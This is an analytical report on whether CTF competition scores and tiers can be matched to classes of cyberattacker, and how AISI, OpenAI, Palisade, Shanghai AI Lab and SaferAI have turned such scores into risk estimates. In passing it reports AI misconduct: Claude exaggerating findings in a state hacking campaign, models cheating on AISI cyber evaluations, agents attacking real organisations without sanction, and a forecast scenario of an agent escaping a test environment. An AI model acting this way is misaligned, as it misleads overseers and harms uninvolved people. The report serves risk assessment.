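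People chose the targets and built the system that directed the agents. They also approved the main decisions, such as when to move from reconnaissance to an attack, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results. These tasks may have taken only 10–20% of the effort, but the operation would have had no purpose without them, and contests test few of them.

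The group mostly used open-source tools that professional security testers use, and developed little malware. Based on its tools alone, it might rank as "intermediate" on the STIX sophistication scale, well below the top level for state actors, but classifying it by its sponsor would place it much higher. A contest-style test of the agent might have predicted some of the technical work, but could not have identified who was giving the orders.

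Anthropic published these findings in November 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the low success rate is a poor guide to what a similar group could do now. By contrast, the undergraduates whom Anthropic later caught producing exploits presumably lacked the intelligence targets and protection that a state can provide. If both groups used the same model, its CTF score would be the same for both.

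### The missing base rates

These cases became known for particular reasons. Leaked files exposed the inner workings of Conti and i-SOON. Lapsus$ sought attention. GTG-1002 used the product of an American company that was watching for misuse. The US government named Guan and accused Positive Technologies, but it has much less reason to publish how its own agencies recruit hackers. Cases like these can show that something happens, but not how often.

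The share of contest players who become attackers and the share of attackers who have ever competed are both unknown. The two are easy to confuse but can differ greatly. Suppose 50,000 of a country's security workers have entered contests, including 200 of its 1,000 state hackers. Then 20% of the state hackers have competed, but only 0.4% of the contest players are state hackers.

In this invented country, a contest record doubles the chance that a security worker is a state hacker, from 0.2% to 0.4%. That could matter to an intelligence analyst with a long list of names, but assuming that a contest player was a state hacker would still be wrong about 249 times out of 250. A news story that mentioned only the 20% could lead readers to think that a contest player probably is a state hacker.

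Real figures would be hard to get. CTFtime, the main public archive of contest results, usually lists players by nickname, and teams often change their names and members, so an investigator who found no contest record for a known attacker could not be sure that the attacker had never competed. Cary and Benincasa's figures for China count appearances instead of people. Nobody has a full list of attackers either, and the most careful ones are the least likely to be on any list.

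Researchers could test whether known attackers were unusually likely to have competed. They could search contest archives for the known nicknames of every hacker named in indictments over ten years, then do the same for a comparison group of security workers of similar age and nationality. This would not cover attackers whom nobody has caught, and it might miss many competitors in both groups, but it would be better evidence than a handful of famous cases.

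### Which attacker classes contain competition-level specialists?

State operations have the best-documented access to people with this level of skill. Chinese state operations seem to get much of that skill from outside, through contest submissions, compulsory reports and contractors, and Guan's case suggests that some contractors also employ contest players directly. Large criminal groups have jobs for such people, as Conti's reverse engineers show, but there is no public measure of how they would do in a professional contest. A group like Lapsus$ may have had no one this skilled, and an insider who already has a login doesn't need this level of skill.

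None of these classes is defined by its specialists. The Defense Science Board's Tier IV comes closest, since its teams discover vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them. But a group can now receive a finished zero-day from a government agency and use it without being able to find another, and the researcher who found it may not belong to any attacker class.

Competition skill matches a job within an operation better than it matches a class of attacker. An AI model that solves professional CTF challenges resembles one of Conti's reverse engineers more than the whole group. A model that finds zero-days in real products is closer to Zhao, whose exploit harmed Uyghurs only after it reached people who already wanted to spy on them.

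## What risk claims have rested on matching test tiers to attackers?

Developers, institutes and commentators have drawn conclusions about whole classes of attacker from tier results. They treat a test result as a description of some real attacker, then infer the risk from that. Testers usually report the result carefully, but many don't say which real attackers it corresponds to, and readers have made both reassuring and alarming assumptions.

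### Reassurance from low scores

In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, published results for five models already in public use. AISI (2024) gave them 83 picoCTF challenges for high-school students, 12 CSAW challenges for university students and 10 private challenges written by experts. A model passed a challenge if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts. The most capable models solved more than half of the picoCTF challenges. On CSAW they could sometimes reverse-engineer a file, but they made no progress on other kinds of problem. They did about as well on the private challenges as on the public ones, so they had probably not just memorised published solutions.

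AISI ran these tests because models might help people carry out cyberattacks, but it didn't say which attackers the models could or could not help, and it wrote that its work gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe". The results are reassuring only if serious attacks take at least university-level skill and a model less skilled than its user is no help. Lapsus$ is a counterexample to the first assumption, since it broke into large companies by tricking their employees. The second is doubtful because even an expert can save time by giving a model the easy work.

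The evidence that models "struggled" at university level was also weak. There were only 12 challenges, so each counted for more than 8 percentage points, and a couple of lucky solves could have changed the conclusion.

OpenAI drew a firmer conclusion about risk from similar results. Its early system cards reported scores on high-school, collegiate and professional challenges. OpenAI used low scores as evidence that a model fell below a risk level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which models need stronger safeguards. OpenAI stated this conclusion itself, but readers still had to work out why a model that fails collegiate challenges would be of little use to the attackers OpenAI was worried about. This reasoning is plausible for attackers who need new exploits, but much less so for those who send phishing emails.

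In November 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a template for "inability" arguments, which are structured cases that an AI system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Such an argument depends on how hard the testers tried to make the model succeed. AISI later found that better instructions and tools raised a leading model's score on one set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Results it published in March 2026 suggest that tests with modest limits on computing power understate what models can do on cyber tasks. The 2024 models failed under particular limits, so an attacker with more patience or money might have got further with them.

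The reassurance did not last long in any case. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the best models completed apprentice-level tasks just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and about 50% of the time by late 2025. In 2025, AISI also tested the first model that could complete even one expert-level task. OpenAI gave a model its first "High" cyber rating in February 2026, 21 months after AISI's post. The 2024 results were probably about right for that year's models, but they were badly out of date two years later.

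### Comparisons with students and elite teams

In March 2025 Anthropic compared a year of Claude's progress on CTF challenges with moving from high-school to undergraduate level. The comparison conveys the speed of progress well, but it is hard to use for anything else. None of the attacker scales has a level for undergraduates, and the Chinese undergraduates whom Anthropic later caught producing exploits were dangerous mainly because they had a capable model, not because of their year of study. The comparison also stops at undergraduate level. Readers who extend it to professionals and then to state hackers go beyond what it covers, and the last step switches from grading tasks to classifying organisations.

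Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, made a more dramatic claim in *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025). The group entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three live contests. In the hardest, the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, GPT-5 came 25th of 368 active teams. The paper's abstract describes this as outperforming 93% of humans, and its introduction as outperforming 93% of "human experts".

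The 93% is correct for teams, since GPT-5 finished ahead of 343 of the 368 active ones. But a team counted as "active" if it solved at least one challenge, which is a generous definition of an expert. The percentage also depends heavily on which teams are counted. The same finish put GPT-5 ahead of about 97% of all 715 registered teams, but only 75% of the best 100.

Reworr and colleagues also point out that GPT-5 finished between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world, which came 24th and 26th. If the third-ranked team can come 24th, a single qualifying round is a poor guide to strength, perhaps because strong teams try only hard enough to qualify.

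The individual solves are better evidence. In a cryptography challenge called Empties, players had to recover a secret key from 19 signed messages. The signing program hid each bit of the key with random noise, but the noise was a 1 only about 42% of the time. The messages contain 760 noisy observations of each bit, of which about 319 should be 1s if the bit is 0 and about 441 if it is 1. Assuming the observations are roughly independent, the standard deviation is about 14, so the two cases are almost nine standard deviations apart and a solver can read off the key with very few errors. Fewer than 10% of the teams solved Empties. GPT-5 Pro took 35 minutes, while the fastest human team took 25 minutes and the median team almost six hours.

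This is impressive mathematics, and it would help an attacker who had to break a home-made signature scheme, but few attackers ever need to. The researchers also did some of the supporting work themselves. They pasted challenges into ChatGPT or used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and when ChatGPT got a solution wrong, they showed it the error message.

Unlike AISI in 2024, Reworr and colleagues explicitly drew conclusions about attackers from their test results. They wrote that AI could now solve problems that used to need teams of trained specialists, and that anyone with a ChatGPT subscription had access to it. They expected cheaper attacks and recommended restricting the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. However, they acknowledged that AI could not yet conduct full operations autonomously and still needed people to help chain exploits into a campaign.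 The attacker in their argument is therefore a novice who gets specialist-level help from AI with one part of an attack. Competition scores can't show whether that uplift would be enough for the novice to complete an attack.

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised controlled trial that AISI commissioned to see how access to AI affects less-skilled attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants worked on cybersecurity challenges. A trial like this measures the effect on people directly, without guessing which people a model's solo score represents. Unlike real attackers, though, the participants had prepared targets and didn't have to worry about the police.

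Contest results have also supported the opposite claim, that the best people are still ahead of AI. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an August 2026 report from Hack The Box, which runs hacking contests and training. In one contest, a human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best team using AI solved 32. But that contest took place in November 2025, before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, so the "still" in the headline was based on nine-month-old results.

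The rest of the data gives more reason for concern. Teams using AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall and 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%, and the best of them worked three to four times faster than the best human-only teams. A criminal who can easily switch victims might well prefer being able to solve 32 challenges quickly over solving 36 slowly. By the 2026 edition of Hack The Box's main contest, 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agents, which makes it increasingly hard to define a "best human team". Fifteen teams solved every challenge that year, up from three in 2025, although Pogorelec notes that the contest's design had also changed.

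### Expert-level scores and "state-level" attackers

AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that no model could complete an expert-level task, its highest tier, before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

The 73% figure is an average over five runs of each task, so it doesn't show how much repeated attempts would help an attacker. If the model had a 73% chance of solving any task on each attempt, an attacker who could try five times would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.27⁵). But if it always solved 73% of the tasks and never solved the rest, more attempts wouldn't help. Each run could also use up to 50 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), compared with 2.5 million for the two easier levels. An attacker who could use fewer tokens might do worse.

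Cheating is another complication. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Unless somebody checks how a model got a flag, one it got by exploiting a mistake in the test setup counts the same as one it earned.

AISI based its conclusion about attacks on a separate simulation of a company network, which showed that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access. AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. It did not claim that the 73% result put the model on a level with any class of attacker, and wrote that even expert-level challenges test specific skills in isolation.

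Readers who go from "expert" to "state hacker" are therefore making an inference that AISI did not make. The CyberScoop headline about small actors running "state-level hacking campaigns" encourages the same comparison, although it summarised Anthropic's cases of misuse, not a contest score. "State-level" could refer to technical skill, the number of targets or the resources behind an operation. An undergraduate with a good model might have the skill and perhaps reach as many targets, but would not have the resources.

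Some journalists have also reported that models are outgrowing the tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost 100% of the time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite, even with the smaller token budget. Mythos Preview scored only 73% on expert-level tasks, so the longest tasks and the "expert" ones are probably not the same. Once a model solves nearly every task, its score shows only that its ability exceeds the test's range, so matching it to a type of attacker takes even more guesswork.

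The risk also depends on who can use the model. AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on its cyber tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. One open-weight model matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on the narrow tasks, but on simulated networks it matched only the older Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Its tier scores alone would therefore have made it look three months more advanced than its network results did.

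### One benchmark, several attackers

People have used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 "professional-level" tasks, with different attackers in mind. If competition tiers really corresponded to attacker classes, its users should have had the same attacker in mind.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) used Cybench to assess the risk from a "semi-knowledgeable malicious actor" who attacks known vulnerabilities with a model's help. This actor sounds closer to AISI's apprentice than to a professional. By contrast, Meta used the same tasks to judge whether models met a professional standard, and SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, uses Cybench results in scenarios that include a ransomware syndicate based on OC3.

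Shanghai AI Lab's pairing could make sense. A person with some knowledge might use a model because the tasks are beyond them, so the difficulty of the tasks need not match the skill of the attacker. But then the test should include such a person, and in the lab's experiment the model worked alone, with instructions that described it as a skilled professional and top CTF player. The lab had chosen CTF challenges to measure uplift and used a separate experiment to measure autonomous attacks, but its CTF experiment measured autonomy too.

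The best model Shanghai AI Lab tested, DeepSeek-R1-0528, solved 25% of the tasks. The lab subtracted the success rate from 1 to get a "safety score", so this model scored 0.75 and a model that solved nothing scored a perfect 1. This gives every task equal weight in measuring risk, although almost all of the solved tasks had first solve times under 11 minutes. A perfect score would also be misleading for a model that writes convincing phishing emails but cannot solve a CTF challenge.

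Shanghai AI Lab concluded that no model had crossed its "yellow line" for cyber offence, an early-warning threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. It stated every step of its argument, including its assumption of a semi-knowledgeable attacker, so its reasoning is easier to check than most. The weak step is inferring how much a model would help a person from how well the model scores alone. If the assumed attacker were an expert, the scores would be the same, but the conclusion might need to change.

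### A forecast built on OC3

A 2026 forecast of "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", or HACCAs, matches AI systems to an attacker class much more explicitly. The forecasters define a HACCA as a system that can carry out a sustained attack from start to finish without human supervision. It must be able to run operations at least equivalent to RAND's OC3, the level of cybercrime syndicates.

They chose OC3 because they think operations at this level change from opportunistic attacks into strategic campaigns, citing the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They also think states would find systems at this level worth developing. Besides exploit skill, a HACCA would by definition need most of the abilities that a contest leaves out: it would have to set up its own infrastructure, coordinate copies of itself, acquire money and computing power, avoid detection and improve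 over time.

The estimated arrival date has a narrower basis, the growth of AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert would take, that the model completes half the time. The forecasters assumed that a HACCA needs a horizon of one working month, or about 192 hours, and counted how many doublings were left. On AISI's cyber tasks, the horizon was 1 hour and 20 minutes in about mid-2025. Reaching 192 hours, which is 144 times as long, would take about 7.2 doublings (log₂ 144). At eight months per doubling, models would get there in spring 2030. A similar calculation with software tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave late 2028.

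Newer measurements shift the dates. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months instead of eight. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The last two rows of the table apply the forecasters' method to these figures.

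| Measurement | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software tasks, December 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 7 months | 4.9 | Late 2028 |
| AISI, cyber tasks, mid-2025 | 1 h 20 min | 8 months | 7.2 | Spring 2030 |
| AISI, same start, faster rate | 1 h 20 min | 4.7 months | 7.2 | Spring 2028 |
| Lyptus, cyber tasks, February 2026 | About 3 h | 5.7 months | 6.0 | Late 2028 |

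The later end of the forecast, 2030, therefore looks too late for the horizon itself. Even spring 2028 may be too late, because AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both of its trends, though it was unclear whether their results were part of a new, faster trend.

An OC3 operation, though, involves much more work than a one-month horizon covers. An OC3 team could put in 10,400 hours over six months, which is 54 times the forecasters' working month. If an AI model had to handle all of that as one task, its horizon would need to double almost six more times. That would take about 27 more months at AISI's faster rate and delay the date to mid-2030. This requirement is probably too strict, because a team divides up its work and copies of a model could do the same. The model's horizon would then need to cover only the longest piece of work that cannot be divided, and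 nobody has measured that for an OC3 operation.

The forecast date also depends on which kind of attack AI is expected to match. The forecasters cite an average of about four days from an intruder's first access to the launch of ransomware. If that counts as 32 working hours, AI would reach it in spring 2027 at AISI's faster rate, a year before the one-month mark. The same OC3 group can carry out both a routine criminal attack and a months-long campaign, so there are at least two possible dates for when AI will match a ransomware gang.

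However, limited reliability could make a model less capable of real attacks than its time horizon suggests. A model with a one-month horizon fails half of its month-long tasks. The forecasters note that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could do software tasks of 6 hours and 34 minutes at 50% reliability but only 55 minutes at 80%. If an operation had five steps that an attacker could try only once each, a 50% chance of success at each step would give an overall chance of about 3%, and an 80% chance would give about 33%. Attackers can often repeat steps that take few resources, such as developing an exploit, but setting off an alarm may end the operation.

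The largest gap is that task length captures only part of the definition of a HACCA. METR's and AISI's tasks test some of the skills a HACCA would need, but the forecasters acknowledge that they don't cover long-term secrecy, coordination between agents or adapting to an opponent. They call their dates a "suggestive sketch", which seems fair, because the calculation only estimates when models will manage long tasks. The reader has to assume that models will be able to do everything else an OC3 group does by then.

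Parts of the forecasters' scenario have happened earlier than they imagined. They described an American intelligence agency losing control of a HACCA in 2029, after the system escaped from a test environment. In 2026, agents in a cyber evaluation compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). AISI also reported that agents in one of its own tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Although these incidents do not show that an agent could fund itself or run a campaign for months, they show that agents can attack real targets without anyone telling them to, so it would be a mistake to wait for a full OC3 match before taking precautions.

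### From tiers to "Critical"

OpenAI now bases its most serious cyber rating, "Critical", on what a model can do to real systems. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two ways for a model to reach that rating. Without human intervention, it can find zero-days of every severity level and develop working exploits for them in many hardened (strengthened against attack) real-world critical systems. Or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

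Neither condition refers to students, professionals or a class of attacker. A lone model could meet the first condition without the money or staff of an OC3 group, while a state agency that relied on old flaws and human spies might not meet it.

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The evidence was quite different from the professional CTF scores OpenAI had reported in February. OpenAI reported that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome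 browser that runs JavaScript. During the test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit.

Experts then directed tests on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built an exploit that took effect when the browser opened a web page, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user full control. These results need less interpretation than a contest score because the software's maintainers can confirm that the flaws are real.

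The Critical level also uses vague terms, particularly "many" and "hardened". Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and that Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top tier. Irregular's targets differed from OpenAI's, so this doesn't contradict OpenAI's rating, but it leaves open how many well-protected systems Astra could break into. OpenAI also does not specify which of the two conditions Astra met, though its published examples mostly concern the first.

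Google DeepMind's framework refers to types of attacker as potential thieves of a model's weights. A company can plan for such thieves without claiming that its model has their skills.

The definition of Critical doesn't specify an attacker class, so the risk from a Critical model depends largely on who can use it and for what. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. These measures make Astra less useful to a criminal than its rating alone would suggest. This protection may not last, because users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, one with Astra's abilities could appear between January and April 2027, and its users could include every class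 of attacker from OC1 upwards.

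## Can competition scores be converted into risk estimates for each attacker class?

In December 2025, SaferAI tried to estimate how much harm each improvement in a competition score adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses results on Cybench, the set of 40 CTF tasks, and a second benchmark, BountyBench, to estimate how much more damage attackers would do each year with a model of that ability. It covers nine attack scenarios and assigns each to one of RAND's levels, from OC1 to OC5.

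### Four numbers multiplied together

For each scenario, SaferAI estimates how many groups carry out this kind of attack, how often each tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much a success costs the victim. Multiplying the four numbers gives the expected loss per year. SaferAI first does this assuming attackers get no useful help from AI, then asks how the numbers would change if they had a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.

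In SaferAI's most fully documented scenario, ten-person OC3 ransomware gangs attack small businesses. SaferAI assumes that without AI there are 10 such gangs, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and a loss of about $0.8 million per success. That makes 2,000 attempts, 128 successes and about $102 million in losses a year.

These numbers are based on rougher guesses. To get 10 gangs, SaferAI started with about 700 ransomware affiliates, which are groups that rent their ransomware from a larger operator. It assumed that about 200 of them were OC3 groups, that 40% of those attacked companies of the right size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those broke in through software flaws. Its plausible range is 1 to 40 gangs. Three methods of estimating the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400 a year. SaferAI chose 200, giving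 most weight to the lowest figure, which was its estimate of how much work ten people could manage.

The result is roughly consistent with actual ransom payments. If everyone in the ransomware business earned as much as these gang members, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, and victims paid about $813 million in 2024. But this comparison doesn't test the estimated cost of recovery, which makes up the other four-fifths of the estimated loss per attack.

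### A chain of steps

The 6.4% comes from a chain of steps that SaferAI took from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. SaferAI treats every step as necessary and asks how likely the gang is to complete it, given that it completed the previous one. The chance of the whole attack succeeding is the product of these conditional probabilities:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₂) × …

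Each term can also depend on the benchmark result, so a better model can raise it. SaferAI did not ask experts to adjust steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success.

| Step in the ransomware attack | Chance without AI | Benchmark used to adjust it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | BountyBench |
| Running malicious code | 50% | BountyBench |
| Gaining more rights | 70% | BountyBench |
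| Mapping the network | 85% | None |
| Moving between machines | 65% | Cybench |
| Collecting data | 90% | None |
| Controlling the malware remotely | 90% | None |
| Taking the data out | 85% | None |
| Encrypting files and blocking recovery | 80% | Cybench |

In an invented example, a lone attacker has a 20% chance of developing an exploit, a 10% chance of tricking an employee into running it, a 20% chance of staying unnoticed and a 25% chance of collecting a payment. The whole attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25). If a model that excels at CTF challenges raises the chance of developing an exploit, which is the skill that contests test, to 80%, the attack still succeeds only four times in 1,000.

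The attack has become four times as likely to succeed. Whether that is a small change depends on how many people try it, because if thousands do, total losses quadruple too.

A model can add less to a step that the attacker already does well. SaferAI's gang has a 50% chance of getting its code to run, so perfect help with that step could at most double its overall chance of success, from 6.4% to 12.8%. Perfect help with all three steps linked to BountyBench would raise it to only about 30% by this estimate.

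The chain simplifies real attacks, as SaferAI acknowledges. In the chain, each step either succeeds or fails, and one failure ends the attack. A real gang that could not reach every machine might encrypt the ones it could reach and still get paid.

### From a score to a single task

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real software instead of contest challenges. It covers 25 open-source systems containing 40 flaws for which organisations had paid rewards (bug bounties) of $10 to $30,485. Each flaw provides three tasks. In Detect, the agent gets the code and a running copy of the system, and has to find a flaw and exploit it. In Exploit, it also gets a description of the flaw. In Patch, it has to repair the flaw without breaking the software.

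One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for AI developers. Its code failed to check whether a user was authorised to delete a project, so one customer could delete another's. To pass Detect, an agent must find this flaw and write a program that carries out the deletion. The program must work on the original system and fail on a copy with the flaw fixed. An agent that found a flaw nobody had catalogued would usually get no credit, unless its attack also triggered one of the general checks, for example by crashing the server.

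With up to three attempts per task, the best scores at launch were 12.5% on Detect, 67.5% on Exploit and 90% on Patch. By describing the flaw to the agent that led on Detect, Zhang and colleagues nearly quadrupled its success rate, to 47.5% on Exploit. The gap between that agent's two scores resembles the one between attackers who find their own flaws and those who use known ones.

SaferAI used only Detect, the hardest of the three. It describes a model's ability by the hardest task the model can solve, and asks experts to assume that the model can solve every easier task. Actual results don't fit this assumption. The best agent solved five Detect tasks, which SaferAI, using AI models to judge difficulty, had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest in a list of 47 (the original had 40). SaferAI added up these ranks, which gave 113, and counted how many of the easiest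 tasks it could include before their ranks exceeded that total. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, and the 15th would bring the sum to 120, so SaferAI treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones.

Cybench measures a task's difficulty by its first solve time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model SaferAI considered, had solved about 20 of the 37 tasks it was given, which SaferAI converted to a first solve time limit of about 45 minutes. But the human experts had considered only five Cybench tasks, and the hardest one below that limit had a first solve time of 11 minutes. Their estimates for "current" AI therefore describe a model clearly weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

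SaferAI compared two cases. The "current" case uses the best models of October 2025, with their scores converted in this way. The "saturated" case assumes a model that can solve the hardest task SaferAI selected from each benchmark.

### Nine experts and a language model

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each of ten quantities at five levels of task difficulty, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and revised them. The process took so much of the experts' time that SaferAI did it for only one scenario, the OC3 attack on small businesses.

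For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five characters, including a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values. So no panel of human experts has estimated how much AI helps attackers at OC1, OC2, OC4 or OC5.

SaferAI also ran the simulated experts on the small-business scenario to compare them with the human panel. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounds these differences, and in some cases the human panel's estimates of the total increase in risk were more than ten times as large. SaferAI thinks the simulated experts' estimates may be systematically too low. Nobody has measured the actual increase, so the comparison can't show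 which group is closer to the truth.

SaferAI combined the estimates using Monte Carlo sampling. It turned each expert's range into a probability distribution, drew a random value from each distribution, multiplied the values together and repeated this many times. In each repetition, all the values came from the same expert, so a consistently pessimistic expert's estimates were not mixed with those of more optimistic experts.

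The resulting ranges are very wide. For the small-business scenario with current AI, the simulated experts' estimates gave a 5% chance that annual losses were below $8.8 million and a 5% chance that they were above $1.75 billion, nearly 200 times as much. In the saturated case, the equivalent range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. The two ranges mostly overlap, so the estimates suggest an increase but leave its size uncertain.

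### Results for each level

| Scenario | Attack | Estimated change with current AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 phishing | Tricking staff and altering payment details on invoices | Largest increase of the nine |
| OC2 data breach | Using bought passwords to steal data for extortion | Increase, though the chance of success did not improve |
| OC2 access broker | Stealing passwords and selling them | Increase |
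| OC3 denial of service | Flooding a bank or retailer with traffic | Increase |
| OC3 ransomware, small business | Exploiting public-facing software | Increase |
| OC3 ransomware, large business | The same, against better defences | Decrease |
| OC4 sabotage, smaller facility | Cutting power through a regional electricity company | Increase |
| OC4 sabotage, larger facility | The same, against a company serving several US states | Increase |
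| OC5 espionage | Stealing weapons designs with malware that rewrites itself | Decrease |

Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios with current AI, and rose further with saturated AI. OC1 had the largest increase with current AI, which fits the common view that AI helps unskilled attackers most, but SaferAI found no consistent pattern across the levels. In the larger OC4 scenario, for example, the simulated experts thought current AI could not help much with sophisticated exploits but saturated AI could.

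The two decreases are suspicious. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would mislead skilled operators or get in their way, but SaferAI also noticed a statistical cause. The simulated experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the no-AI baseline. Cutting off the highest values lowers the average, even if the most likely value stays the same. OC5 has only one scenario, so this flaw affects everything the study concludes about the most capable states.

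A single risk figure for an attacker class such as OC3 would be misleading. The three OC3 scenarios involve groups of similar size and budget, yet estimated losses rose in two and fell in the third. Each estimate is for a particular combination of attacker, target and type of attack. A figure for OC3 as a whole would require many more scenarios and a way to weight them. SaferAI says that covering more of the total risk accurately would take many more models.

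SaferAI paired the ransomware and sabotage scenarios to see whether AI would let attackers move up to larger victims. At OC3, AI mostly increased attacks on small businesses. At OC4, more attackers went after the larger facilities, particularly in the saturated case, but successful attacks on them increased less than those on small ones. Even if a model makes a group better at exploits, the group may just attack more victims of the kind it already knows.

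### Scores for skills the benchmarks don't test

The OC1 phishing scenario depends mainly on deception, which neither benchmark tests. The simulated experts explained the large increase by pointing out that models can write personalized emails and research their targets. Those abilities are a good reason to expect more phishing, but they have little to do with a model's score on cryptography tasks. The estimate would have been the same for a model that excelled at CTF challenges but wrote poorly.

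SaferAI acknowledges that it had no suitable benchmark for social engineering. It made a similar substitution for ransom negotiations, using Cybench to estimate how often victims would pay. It reasoned that cryptography tasks give some indication of how well a model could encrypt files, which might affect the negotiation. Many of the human experts found it hard to estimate this step from the benchmark. They noted that a model's abilities used to rise together, so a model that was good at programming was probably also good at negotiating. Newer training methods, however, can make a model much better at technical work without improving its writing.

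SaferAI also used BountyBench to estimate how many gangs would attempt these attacks, which depends partly on non-technical matters. Some of the experts said the hardest part of becoming a ransomware affiliate was getting an operator to accept you. LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. BountyBench tests the ability to find flaws in web software, which does not give an attacker the deposit or reputation needed to be accepted.

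The experts disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100% but the number of attacks has no limit. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder. Because the total is calculated directly from these quantities, the estimates are least certain for the most capable models, for which people most need a forecast. Some answers were also odd. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same figure for every level of difficulty.

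The experts' estimates rose more steeply with task difficulty on BountyBench than on Cybench. SaferAI suggests that BountyBench may be more relevant to the steps it was paired with, or that the five BountyBench tasks may have covered a wider range of difficulty. The first explanation would mean that the experts learned more from flaws in real software than from contest challenges, but the study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

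SaferAI defends publishing such uncertain numbers on the grounds that they let experts see exactly where they disagree. This is an advantage over tier labels such as "professional-level". Someone who thinks a gang makes 400 attempts a year instead of 200 can change that number and see the baseline loss double. SaferAI also warns against using the exact figures for decisions and says they are not a forecast. It thinks comparisons between scenarios can still help set priorities, though the two doubtful decreases suggest caution even about the direction of a change.

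### The two cases in late 2026

SaferAI's "current" case is out of date, and its "saturated" case probably better describes today's strongest models. The best agent in the "current" case could find only one in eight of BountyBench's flaws, most of which are in software much less heavily defended than major web browsers. Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra have since found and exploited zero-days in those browsers, although these achievements don't translate into exact scores on Cybench or BountyBench.

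For the small-business scenario, moving to that case raised the simulated experts' most likely number of gangs from 12 to 18, and of attempts per gang from 215 to 250. The chance of getting into the network rose from 66% to 77%, but the chance of running malicious code fell slightly, from 61% to 60%. A model that can do everything the weaker one can should be at least as useful, but SaferAI reports several such reversals in the simulated estimates.

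Saturation also limits the method, because once a model can solve the hardest tasks, further improvement no longer changes the estimate. SaferAI chose benchmarks that models had not yet mastered so that it could forecast the effects of better models.

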